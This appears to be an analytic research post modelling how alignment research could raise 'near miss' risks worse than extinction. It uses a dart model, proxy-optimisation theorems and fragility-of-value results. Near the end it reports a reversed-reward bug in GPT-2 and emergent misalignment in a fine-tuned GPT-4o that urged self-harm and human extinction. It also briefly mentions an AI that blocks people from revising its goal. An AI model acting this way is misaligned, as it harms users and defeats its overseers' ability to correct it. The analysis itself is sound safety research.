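Some of the failures they describe resemble near misses. An AI whose goal is too narrow might provide most of what people consume but leave out something essential, such as fresh water or oxygen. An AI whose goal is too broad might also supply something lethal, such as a new, addictive drug that causes bliss. In both cases people die, and utility drops to zero. In the model, living people never consume less than a subsistence level, and their utility is never negative. If misalignment means immediate extinction, expected welfare is (1 − p₃) times welfare under an aligned AI. Under these assumptions, any reduction in p₃ raises expected welfare.

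The restriction to non-negative utility matters a great deal. In the version with the highest risk aversion, utility is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. Utility stays below 1 however rich people become. If an AI somehow kept people alive at half the subsistence level, the formula would give −1, and at a tenth of it, −9. Growiec and Prettner don't apply the formula to such cases, and consumption is a poor measure of torment. But if people in the model could survive below subsistence, the formula would make deprivation far worse than wealth is good.

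Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of misalignment a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. With 30% annual growth, a 3% discount rate and moderately high risk aversion, their table puts the limit at 0.0028, or 0.28%, though their text gives it as 0.0028%. With somewhat lower risk aversion, the limit is about 45%. If half of all misaligned AIs instead produced futures as bad as the aligned future is good, both limits would fall by a third, to about 0.19% and 30%.

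With this change, alignment research could also do harm. Suppose it reduced p₃ from 50% to 40% but raised the share of misaligned AIs that produce such terrible futures from zero to half. The expected loss would rise from 50% to 60% of the value of the aligned future.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines another assumption that would rule out the effect. This assumption, which the paper calls "Dichotomy", is that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever we do. A future much worse than extinction would be neither. The paper rejects Dichotomy, partly because a dictator with permanent control of the world could make society anything from maximally bad to maximally good.

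Forethought also shows that reducing extinction risk can do harm even if no outcome has negative value. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the original future has a value of 1, expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The harm comes from making good outcomes worse, which x, y and z don't describe.

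### Surviving and Flourishing

In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell write the expected value of the future as approximately S × F. S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the average value of the future if we avoid such an outcome, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates the model with an S of 80% and an F of 10%. Raising S to 100% would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising F to 100% would add 72%.

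Extinction has a value of zero in this model, but other futures can have negative value. MacAskill and Trammell count s-risks as part of F, so S can rise while the expected value of the future falls.

The first example, with a near miss at 3, shows how this can happen. Survival rises from 40% to 50%, but the average value of futures with survivors falls from 0.25 to −0.08. Forethought's paper splits such a change into two parts. The "existential impact" is the change in the chance of survival multiplied by the old average value, here 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. The "trajectory impact" is the new chance of survival multiplied by the change in average value, here 0.50 × −0.33 = −0.165. They sum to −0.14, which matches the earlier rise in expected disvalue.

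MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is currently positive, and therefore that raising S is good. In the example, F starts out positive if k is below 4. Research that reduced extinction risk would then do good on average if it divided the probability removed from extinction between near misses and good outcomes in their existing ratio of one to three. But alignment research could also change that ratio, as it does in the example.

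*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that, without further evidence, we should expect the probability removed from extinction to move to worlds only slightly better than those in which people soon die out. In that case k would be just below 1, and preventing extinction would do only a little good.

MacAskill and Trammell give a reason to expect worlds saved from extinction to be worse than average. Worlds that need saving are more likely to be badly run. In their illustration, half of all possible worlds are well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and half are badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected F is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth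 about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

They add that the expected F of a rescued world might be negative even when the average over all worlds is positive. In their illustration, if badly run worlds had an F of −2% instead of 1%, the average over all worlds would still be 8.5%, but the average for rescued worlds would be about −1%.

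## A worked model of shrinking error

The probabilities in the last table were arbitrary. To derive them, we need an account of how research changes an AI's values. Steven Byrnes offered one in his discussion with MichaelStJules, where he compared alignment to darts. The bullseye represents the peace and prosperity that almost everybody wants. The areas with very negative scores represent AIs that want something vaguely resembling what their programmers meant, and a miss represents a paperclip maximiser. Alignment research improves the thrower's aim.

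MichaelStJules thought explicit modelling, with tests of how much the answer depends on the assumptions, could help show how large the downside risks are. The model below is a small, illustrative attempt at this, and none of its numbers is an estimate of a real risk.

### From errors to outcomes

This model represents an AI's values as a point on a plane, with the intended values at the centre. The two dimensions stand for two independent ways of going wrong, such as how much the AI cares about suffering and which things it counts as minds. The error in each dimension follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ. A larger σ means larger errors on average, and research makes σ smaller. In his Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik similarly suggests human values plus some random noise as a crude model of what a near-miss AI might want.

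Two circles around the centre of the board, with radii r1 = 1 and r2 = 3, separate the outcomes. The outcome is good if the AI lands inside the inner circle, a near miss if it lands in the ring between the circles, and extinction if it lands beyond the outer one. On Byrnes's board only some areas have terrible scores, but here every point in the ring is a near miss. The average disvalue of a near miss, k, therefore includes any parts of the ring that are fairly harmless.

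For normal errors in two dimensions, the chance of landing further than r from the centre is exp(−r²/2σ²), where exp(x) means e to the power of x. This gives the three probabilities:

- pG = 1 − exp(−r1²/2σ²)
- pE = exp(−r2²/2σ²)
- pN = exp(−r1²/2σ²) − exp(−r2²/2σ²)

The last column of the table shows near misses as a share of all failures, that is, of near misses and extinctions together.

| σ | Good | Near miss | Extinction | Near-miss share of failures |
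|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 61% | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 56% | 32% | 63% |
| 1.35 | 24% | 68% | 8% | 89% |
| 1 | 39% | 60% | 1% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 100% |

Near-miss risk rises and then falls, as Tomasik's argument from the endpoints requires, and peaks at 68% when σ is about 1.35. This happens because the most common distance from the centre is σ, not zero. Darts land most densely at the centre, but a ring further out has more area. When σ is between 1 and 3, the most common size of error therefore produces a near miss.

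### When expected disvalue rises

Expected disvalue is close to 1 when σ is extremely large, because extinction is almost certain, and 0 when σ is zero, because the outcome is good. As σ shrinks, k determines whether expected disvalue falls the whole way or rises first.

Suppose research shrinks σ slightly. Some probability x crosses the outer circle, from extinction to near misses, and some probability y crosses the inner circle, from near misses to good outcomes. Nothing jumps across the whole ring in one small step, so z, the probability that moves straight from extinction to good outcomes, is zero. By the formula in the previous section, the step does harm if k is greater than x/(x − y). Differentiating the two exponentials with respect to σ gives

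x/y = (r2²/r1²) × exp(−(r2² − r1²)/2σ²) = 9 × exp(−4/σ²)

When σ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 and x is about nine times y. The AI could then land almost anywhere, so the probability of landing inside a circle is roughly proportional to its area, and the outer circle has nine times the area of the inner one. For every nine percentage points by which the probability of extinction falls, the probability of a near miss rises by eight and the probability of a good outcome rises by one. The step does harm if k is above 9/8, or 1.125.

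As σ shrinks, x/y falls and the break-even value of k climbs. It is 1.21 at σ = 3, 1.43 at σ = 2 and 2.92 at σ = 1.5. At the peak of near-miss risk x equals y, and from there on no value of k makes further research harmful. The lowest break-even value is therefore the one at the very start. If k is at most 1.125, expected disvalue falls throughout. In general the threshold is

r2²/(r2² − r1²)

The threshold depends only on how large the bullseye is compared with the board. It would be 1.8 if near misses ended at a distance of 1.5 instead of 3, and 1.01 if they extended to 10.

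A value of k just above the threshold makes little difference. With k = 1.2, expected disvalue never exceeds 1.014. With k = 3, it climbs to 2.13 near σ = 1.5 and doesn't return to 1 until σ has fallen to about 0.67, when two-thirds of outcomes are good. When near misses are this bad, extinction is so unlikely by that point that almost every failure is a near miss, so expected disvalue drops below 1 only when the chance of a near miss drops below 1/k.

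Further research can also have a different effect from the research done so far. With k = 3 and σ = 1, past research has left expected disvalue well above 1, but any further research lowers it, so someone who regretted that the field had started would still have a reason to continue.

### One terrible near miss in ten

Near misses are unlikely to be equally bad. Suppose one in ten has a disvalue of 5 and the other nine have a disvalue of 0.5, half that of extinction. Then k is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Since this is below 1.125, expected disvalue keeps falling as research advances. But the probability of the worst outcome rises from almost zero to 6.8% before it declines.

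If the worst near misses have a disvalue of 10 instead of 5, k rises to 1.45 and the average behaves differently too. The table shows both cases.

| σ | Chance of the worst outcome | Mean of worst 10%, if the worst is 5 | Expected disvalue, if the worst is 5 | Expected disvalue, if the worst is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.4 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 3.2 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| 1.35 | 6.8% | 3.7 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
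| 1 | 6.0% | 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

In the first case, the tail mean for the worst 10% of outcomes starts at 1, because extinction is certain. At the peak of near-miss risk, the worst 10% consists of 6.8 percentage points of terrible near misses and 3.2 points of extinction, so the tail mean is (6.8 × 5 + 3.2 × 1)/10, or about 3.7. That is almost four times as bad as before any research, even though expected disvalue has fallen by more than a quarter.

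In the second case, as σ shrinks, expected disvalue rises from 1 to a peak of 1.13 near σ = 2 and then falls. It returns to 1 at about σ = 1.19, when 30% of outcomes are good, 66% are near misses and 4% are extinctions. Until research reduces σ to that level, the average outcome is worse than it was at the start.

The step from 5 to 10 crosses the threshold at 6.75. Rarer disasters have to be much worse to have the same effect. If one near miss in a hundred is terrible and the rest still have a disvalue of 0.5, expected disvalue rises at some stage only if the terrible ones are more than 63 times as bad as extinction. If only one in a thousand is terrible, they must be more than about 625 times as bad. Some people would accept a figure far above 625 for an outcome like SignFlip.

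### What the remaining failures look like

Near-miss risk has a peak in this model, but the near-miss share of failures doesn't. The share is

pN/(pN + pE) = 1 − exp(−(r2² − r1²)/2σ²) = 1 − exp(−4/σ²)

which rises steadily from 0% to 100% as σ shrinks. Large errors disappear faster than small ones, so the failures that are still possible lie closer and closer to the centre.

Expected disvalue is also the chance of failure multiplied by the average disvalue of a failure. With k = 1.45, the average disvalue of a failure rises from 1 at the start to 1.28 at σ = 2 and 1.44 at σ = 1, while the chance of failure falls from 100% to 88% and then to 61%. At first, failures get worse faster than they get rarer, and later the reverse is true.

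If k is above 1, the average failure gets worse at every stage, even those at which the future as a whole is improving. Looking only at the failures would therefore give the wrong impression of the research. Even if a failure of alignment would be worse now than before, that isn't necessarily an argument against further research.

Near-miss risk peaks when near misses make up 1 − r1²/r2² of all failures, which here is eight-ninths. In a field where half of the possible failures were near misses, near-miss risk would still be rising as errors shrank. These results depend on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

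Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than r is 1/(1 + r²/2σ²), which shrinks much more slowly as r grows than it does in the normal model. At σ = 0.5, the probabilities are 67% for a good outcome, 28% for a near miss and 5% for extinction, whereas the normal model gives practically no chance of extinction. Near-miss risk peaks at 50%, when near misses are two-thirds of all failures. That share never exceeds eight-ninths. The threshold for k is still 1.125, because it comes from the areas of the two circles when σ is very large. It is therefore the same for any smooth curve that is highest at the centre and falls equally in all directions.

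### More ways to go wrong

Human values probably involve more than two things that an AI could get wrong. With n independent dimensions, the areas of the circles become volumes, and the ratio between them becomes R = (r2/r1)ⁿ. When σ is very large, near misses gain R − 1 points of probability for every point that good outcomes gain, so the threshold for k becomes R/(R − 1). The ring also takes up more of the space, and near-miss risk peaks higher.

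| Dimensions | R | Threshold for k | Peak near-miss risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 2 | 9 | 1.125 | 68% |
| 3 | 27 | 1.04 | 78% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.00002 | 98% |

In ten dimensions, research takes the world from almost certain extinction to an almost certain near miss, and only then to a good outcome. With k = 1.45, expected disvalue peaks at 1.43, compared with 1.13 in two dimensions. If near misses are on average worse than extinction, a complicated target therefore makes the intermediate stage of research much more dangerous.

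The threshold approaches 1 but never drops below it. If the average near miss is no worse than extinction, adding dimensions can't make expected disvalue rise at any stage. So as the number of dimensions grows, whether k is above or below 1 matters more, and its exact value matters less.

The right number of dimensions is unclear. Errors in an AI's values may be closely related, so a system that misunderstands one kind of suffering may misunderstand most kinds. If all the errors came from a few common causes, there would be only a few dimensions, even if a full description of human values were very long. The ratio between the circles also matters. With ten dimensions and an outer circle only 10% wider than the inner one, R is 2.6 and the threshold is 1.63, which is more forgiving than the one-dimensional case in the table.

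### What the model assumes

The model gives exact answers because it leaves out a great deal. Its main assumptions are:

- The errors centre on the intended values, so an AI is as likely to miss in one direction as in any other.
- The spread is the same in every direction, and research shrinks all of it at the same rate.
- Designers always aim at the centre.
- A small enough error always leads to a good outcome.
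- The average disvalue of a near miss stays the same as σ shrinks.
- A good outcome counts 0 and extinction counts 1, whatever suffering either of them contains.

Changing some of these makes little difference, but others can reverse the result.

### Errors that lean one way

A player might throw every dart slightly to the left. Statisticians call such a consistent error bias, and the scatter around it variance. The model has variance but no bias. Suppose designers make the same mistake each time, which moves the average landing point to a distance of 2 from the centre, in the middle of the near-miss ring. The chance of a near miss is then 70% at σ = 1, compared with 60% without the bias, and 96% at σ = 0.5, compared with 14%. As the throws become more consistent, more of them land in the near-miss ring, so the risk of a near miss rises towards 100% and never falls.

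A bias smaller than 1 does no lasting harm, because the darts still end up inside the bullseye. Research can also correct a bias, but only if someone notices it. A group of designers who all forgot about nonhuman minds, as in one of Gloor's examples, might never notice their mistake.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured bias and variance in the mistakes of existing language models. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. Error counted as bias when the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and as variance when its answers varied. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions and software repairs. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

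In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

Those results don't show whether the errors in the dart model would centre on the target. The spread σ describes the different AIs that a research effort might build, whereas the experiments measured how much one finished AI varies between attempts. In the model, a finished AI is a single dart that has already landed. The results are more relevant to how that AI then behaves. If very capable AIs behave inconsistently on hard tasks, an AI with slightly wrong values may not pursue them persistently enough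 to fill galaxies with anything. But the models in the experiments, such as Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and most tasks tested knowledge and skill rather than values.

### Uneven accuracy and the choice of target

Research on darts uses much the same mathematics. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, calculated where a player should aim to maximise their expected score. On a real board the centre is worth 50 points, but the most valuable field is the treble 20, a narrow strip worth 60, so a very accurate player should aim there. Once the spread exceeds 1.6 cm, the best target jumps to the treble 19, towards the bottom of the board. As the spread grows further, the target moves towards the centre, because a bad player does best by making sure of hitting the board.

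The results change if the player's throws spread twice as far vertically as horizontally, which is common because of how people throw. The best place to aim then jumps a second time, to the area around the 11, at a horizontal spread of 2.3 cm. Füllgraf and Gemmer stress that their calculations assume normal errors and the same spread wherever the player aims. The assumption about spread is wrong for professionals, who practise some targets far more than others. Haugh and Wang (2020), in *Play Like the Pros?*, therefore fitted a separate spread for each of several regions of the board, using throws by the world's top 16 players in the 2019 season.

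Accuracy in alignment is also likely to be uneven, since developers can test an AI's everyday behavior but can't test how it would use the resources of a galaxy. Suppose σ is 2 in both dimensions and research then removes all the error in only one of them. The chance of a good outcome rises from 12% to 38%, while the chance of a near miss falls from 56% to 48% and that of extinction from 32% to 13%. Further work on the same dimension can't improve these odds. If the other dimension determined whether minds suffer, researchers could find almost no error in their own tests and still face about an even chance of a near miss.

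The best target also jumps in this model. Suppose designers could aim far off the board, which in the model means certain extinction and a disvalue of 1. With k = 1.45, aiming at the centre gives an expected disvalue above 1 until σ falls to about 1.19, and below 1 after that. The best choice switches abruptly from off the board to the centre, and no target in between ever does better than both. Nobody would want to aim for extinction, but the calculation shows why a designer with poor aim might look for something the model doesn't include, a goal that is neither human values in full nor arbitrary and that stays tolerable if the throw is a little off.

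### Small errors with terrible results

The model assumes that the future goes well if an AI lands within the bullseye, even though its values are slightly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. In the paper's setup, researchers can guarantee only that an agent's values resemble human ones to some stated degree, and the agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. A value function is "catastrophic" if, as the agent's power grows without limit, optimising that function drives the value of the world by human standards towards its lowest possible level.

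In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people and the agent each give every state a value from 0 to 1. The researchers can limit the share of states on which the two disagree. If people give no state a value of 1, any limit that allows even one disagreement also allows a catastrophic value function. The agent could agree with people on every state except the worst one and give that state a 1. A powerful enough optimiser would then find that state and bring it about.

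The example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one train or the other, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. An agent could agree with the first three values but give the crash a 1. It would be right about three-quarters of the states and would still crash the trains. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, and an agent could be right about 1,023 of them and still cause a crash.

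The result is less bleak if people regard many states as perfect. The agent may then be wrong about some states and still have perfect ones among its favourites. For instance, if people rated 300 out of 1,000 states perfect and gave the others at least two different lower ratings, no catastrophic value function could pass a test that limited disagreement to 30%. In a continuous version of the model, though, Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic value functions exist however strict the test is.

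These proofs show that such value functions exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. An agent that agrees with people about every state except the worst one, which it likes best, would be a strange result of ordinary training. The proofs also assume unlimited optimising power. But they show that "close to human values" can mean different things. The dart model more or less defines distance by how bad the consequences are, since everything within the inner circle turns out well. If closeness instead means agreement about most states, or a small difference in the code, an AI can be very close and still be terrible, as in SignFlip.

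A simple way to add such cases is to assume that a fixed share q of the AIs inside the inner circle have a terrible flaw with disvalue d. As σ shrinks to zero, expected disvalue approaches q × d instead of 0. If one such AI in a hundred has a flaw with a disvalue of 5, the limit is 0.05, and the earlier results hardly change. If the flaw has a disvalue of 1,000, the limit is 10, and the average outcome would be ten times as bad as certain extinction even if everyone's aim were perfect. Shrinking σ cannot lower this limit, so researchers would have to reduce q directly.

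### Where the worst near misses lie

Even if every AI inside the bullseye is safe, the threshold of 1.125 holds only if the average disvalue of a near miss stays the same as σ shrinks. In the case with k = 0.95, the terrible near misses made up a tenth of the ring and were spread evenly through it. Suppose they instead fill a band just outside the bullseye, from a distance of 1 to about 1.34, which is also a tenth of the ring by area. They still have a disvalue of 5, and the rest of the ring still has 0.5.

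When σ is very large, the result is the same, because the AI is equally likely to land in any part of the ring and the average is still 0.95. As σ shrinks, expected disvalue first falls slightly, to 0.96 at σ = 2.8. It then climbs to 1.22 at about σ = 0.9, because near misses concentrate in the terrible band, before finally falling. During the last part of that climb, from σ = 1.35 to about 0.9, Tomasik's curve would show near-miss risk falling while the average outcome was still getting worse.

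If the terrible band lies at the outer edge of the ring instead, expected disvalue falls throughout, and faster than when the terrible cases were scattered evenly. At the peak of near-miss risk it is 0.52, compared with 0.73 in the evenly scattered version. All three versions have the same circles, disvalues and share of terrible outcomes by area. They differ only in whether the worst near misses come from AIs that are nearly right, from AIs that are barely on the board, or evenly from across the ring.

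## How bad a near miss would be

In the dart model, the effect of research on expected disvalue depends on k, the average disvalue of a near miss, which is an input to the model. k depends partly on what the AI gets wrong and partly on how powerfully it optimises. A weak optimiser with slightly wrong values may do roughly what people want, but a strong one looks for the state of the world that its values rank highest. If the error makes a terrible state rank highest, the AI will try to bring that state about.

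### A goal with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose goal leaves out something people care about. In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score better on that goal.

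Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, so the world would not yet have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the system's goal.

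Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and that nothing can fall below zero. The system can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, bringing the total to 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

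Under the second theorem, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete goal eventually takes total utility to or below any given level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantee holds exactly when a condition called compactness does. Compactness roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable.

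In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth also asks when maximising a proxy does harm. One of his examples has only two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. People value x + y, but 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best possible world has about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. An AI that maximises only happiness drives beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is zero, happiness ends at about 4.25, and so does the total. A world that started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, would end up slightly better off.

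But suppose that beauty could fall to −10. The AI's goal includes happiness but not beauty, so it would accept any loss of beauty for even the smallest gain in happiness. It would push beauty all the way down to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, the total would be about −96.

To turn these totals into values of k, suppose that extinction means zero of both attributes and that the best possible world is the good outcome. The near miss then has a disvalue of 0.36 if beauty can't fall below zero, 1.9 if it can fall to −10, and 15 if it can fall to −100. The AI makes the same mistake in each case, but the neglected part of the world can become worse. A minimum near zero seems reasonable for beauty, but the minimum for the welfare of minds that the AI runs could be far below zero, because those minds can suffer.

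Neth objects that the second theorem shows optimisation would be very harmful if the minimum were low enough, but not that the minimum is that low. He also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail badly under those too. He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it is now.

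Actual Balance is easier to accept than compactness, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because a world worse than today's could still be much better than extinction, with k well below 1. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would come.

The damage also depends on whether the goal stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can do good if it leaves alone the attributes missing from its goal. It can also do good if people keep revising the goal, provided it neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than they can react. Neth replies that their method for reaching the best outcome requires people to measure attributes that they may have left out because they couldn't measure them. An AI that prevented people from changing its goal would also remove the protection that revision offers.

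### One wrong state in a thousand

An AI can also go wrong through a narrower error. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the agent agreed with people about three of the four possible states but ranked the fourth, a crash, as the best. How much such an error matters depends on the agent's optimising power.

Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a rule that starts with a probability for every state and shifts probability towards the states the agent values. An optimiser with no power changes nothing. More power never lowers the expected value of the world by the agent's standards, and as power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states close to the best the agent can find. A value function counts as catastrophic only if human value approaches its minimum under every such optimiser and every starting distribution that gives every state some probability.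 Cross and colleagues also define a weaker kind, "η-catastrophic", which brings human value down to some level η or below.

One of their optimisers, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, multiplies the starting probability of each state by exp(bv), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The value the agent gives the state is v, and the agent's optimising power is b. If the four railway states start out equally likely, the chance of a crash rises from 25% to 31% at b = 1, 70% at b = 10 and 99% at b = 50.

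In a world with more states, outcomes may improve before they get worse. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states that people value at evenly spaced levels from 0 to 0.9. The agent agrees with them about 999 states but gives the worst one a value of 1.

| Optimising power b | Chance of the worst state | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 13 | 4% | 0.79 |
| 30 | 35% | 0.56 |
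| 50 | 87% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.0005 |

Up to about b = 13, the agent makes the world much better, because its values are almost entirely right. With more power, it increasingly chooses the one state it is wrong about. Its values are the same in every row, so an AI that did good when it was weak could do great harm when it was strong. Neth cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained AI with a simplified measure of reward.

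In the continuous version of the model, a state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions. For example, a state could be the positions of all the atoms in a box. Value functions vary continuously across this space and range from 0 to 1. The researchers can guarantee only that the agent and people rarely disagree by more than some tolerance. They choose the tolerance and how rare larger disagreements must be. However strict they make these limits, some catastrophic value function meets them (Theorem 5.1).

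The proof starts with the human value function and adds a thin spike at its lowest point, where the agent's value rises to 1. After some further adjustments, this is the only place where the agent's value reaches its maximum, so a powerful enough optimiser will find it. Making the spike thinner reduces the share of states on which the agent and people disagree, but doesn't lower the spike. If the spike covered a millionth of the states, a million tests on randomly chosen states would have a 37% chance of missing it. If there is a single worst state, testing the agent there would rule out a spike at exactly that point, but a spike right beside it could do almost as much harm.

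Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their proofs show only that catastrophic proxies exist, so estimating the risk would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. They suggest giving simpler functions a higher probability, because machine learning seems to favour them. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of language could make any function seem likely or unlikely.

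The spike also differs from Tomasik's SignFlip. A spiked function matches people's judgments almost everywhere, so tests may miss it, but only an elaborate error in a very unfortunate place would produce one. A single misplaced minus sign can reverse a function. Because the reversed function conflicts with people's judgments almost everywhere, even a crude test should catch it, unless the reversal happens after the test.

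### The right concerns in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that values everything people value but gives some things too much weight. They call its value function a "tradeoff proxy". Such an AI gives up some of one good thing only to gain more of another, so it ends up at a point where nobody can increase one good thing without reducing another. If people consider any such point terrible, some tradeoff proxy leads there.

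In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or cheaper ingredients and serve more. If the two goals are weighted wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though its objective includes both.

The harm depends heavily on which combinations are possible. Suppose people value 2a + b, while the AI maximises a + 2b. If a and b can't be negative and can't add up to more than 1, the AI chooses only b and achieves half of the value people could have had. If instead their squares can't add up to more than 1, it chooses a mixture and achieves 80% of the best value. The AI has the same wrong weights in both cases. Both outcomes are much better than extinction, if extinction means having no a or b.

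A tradeoff proxy can drive human value to its lowest possible level only if some possible state is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. So an AI that counts suffering as bad, even if it gives suffering too little weight, has no reason to cause suffering that brings about nothing else it values. It might still accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for a larger population.

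### The lowest value may be an empty universe

A "catastrophic" result in this model need not involve suffering. The model places states on a scale from worst to best, and the worst possible state might be an empty universe. Cross and colleagues end by hoping to prevent a "valueless future", which describes extinction at least as well as it describes torment.

Suppose the worst possible future has a value of 0, the best has a value of 1, and extinction has a value of e, which is below 1. If the best future is the good outcome, a near miss that leads to the worst future has a disvalue of 1/(1 − e) on the usual scale. If extinction is the worst possible future, e is 0 and the near miss has a disvalue of 1, the same as extinction. The disvalue is 2 if extinction lies halfway between worst and best, 10 if e is 0.9, and 1,000 if e is 0.999. The same proof can therefore apply to a near miss that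 is no worse than extinction or to one that is a thousand times as bad.

In his Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik mentions "positive utilitarianism", a moral view that counts only happiness and ignores suffering. For this view, e would be 0, because if somebody reversed the sign of an AI's positive utilitarian goal, the AI would try to eliminate happiness but would have no reason to create torment. Tomasik points out that this goal would be safer in SignFlip than either classical or negative utilitarianism.

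### One chance in a million

Tomasik's limit of one in a million for the chance of SignFlip follows from his assumption that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Concern for suffering could then prevent at most a millionth of the maximum, while a probability p of SignFlip would add an expected p times the maximum, so the expected harm would exceed the benefit if p were above one in a million. If concern for suffering prevented only a tenth of the default suffering, the limit would be one in ten million.

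The result is so extreme because someone who wants to reduce a rare thing has little to gain and a lot to lose. Someone who wants more of a rare thing has a lot to gain and little to lose. As Tomasik notes, most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number that could exist, so a reversed paperclip maximiser would destroy little that a paperclip lover values. For a classical utilitarian, the potential gain and loss may be equally large. If the default future is close to neutral, and success would create as much happiness as a sign flip would suffering, trying is worthwhile as long as success is more likely than a sign flip.

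The one-in-a-million figure also depends on how much suffering the default future is assumed to contain. If that future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the limit would be one in a thousand. The calculation compares a world in which people oppose suffering with one in which they don't, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of alignment research. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite beneficial among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure about trying to specify it explicitly in an AGI.

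Tomasik suggests that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds would avoid creating the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser would not. If he is right, less extreme near misses may be milder than wide misses. For someone who counts only suffering, the typical near miss could then have a disvalue below 1, though SignFlip and similar but more realistic scenarios could still account for most of the average disvalue.

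### Reversals in real systems

OpenAI made a sign error of this kind in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. A separate program learned from human ratings and rewarded the model for good text. Training also penalized text that strayed too far from ordinary language. A change to the code accidentally reversed the reward, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

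A bug reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. Normally, this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the language penalty, and the two errors together kept the text fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers called the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and noticed only after it had finished.

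Here, as in SignFlip, the system learned what to produce from information about what people disliked. The incident also shows how a second mistake can turn a harmless failure into a near miss. But the harm was limited to offensive text, and the developers could fix the code and retrain the model. The incident is evidence that such errors can survive ordinary precautions, but not that a much more capable AI would act on a reversed goal long enough to cause a disaster.

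A less tidy kind of reversal, called emergent misalignment, has appeared in newer models. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on examples of insecure computer code. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes included advice that users electrocute themselves, or arguments for wiping out humanity. In the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions selected in advance.

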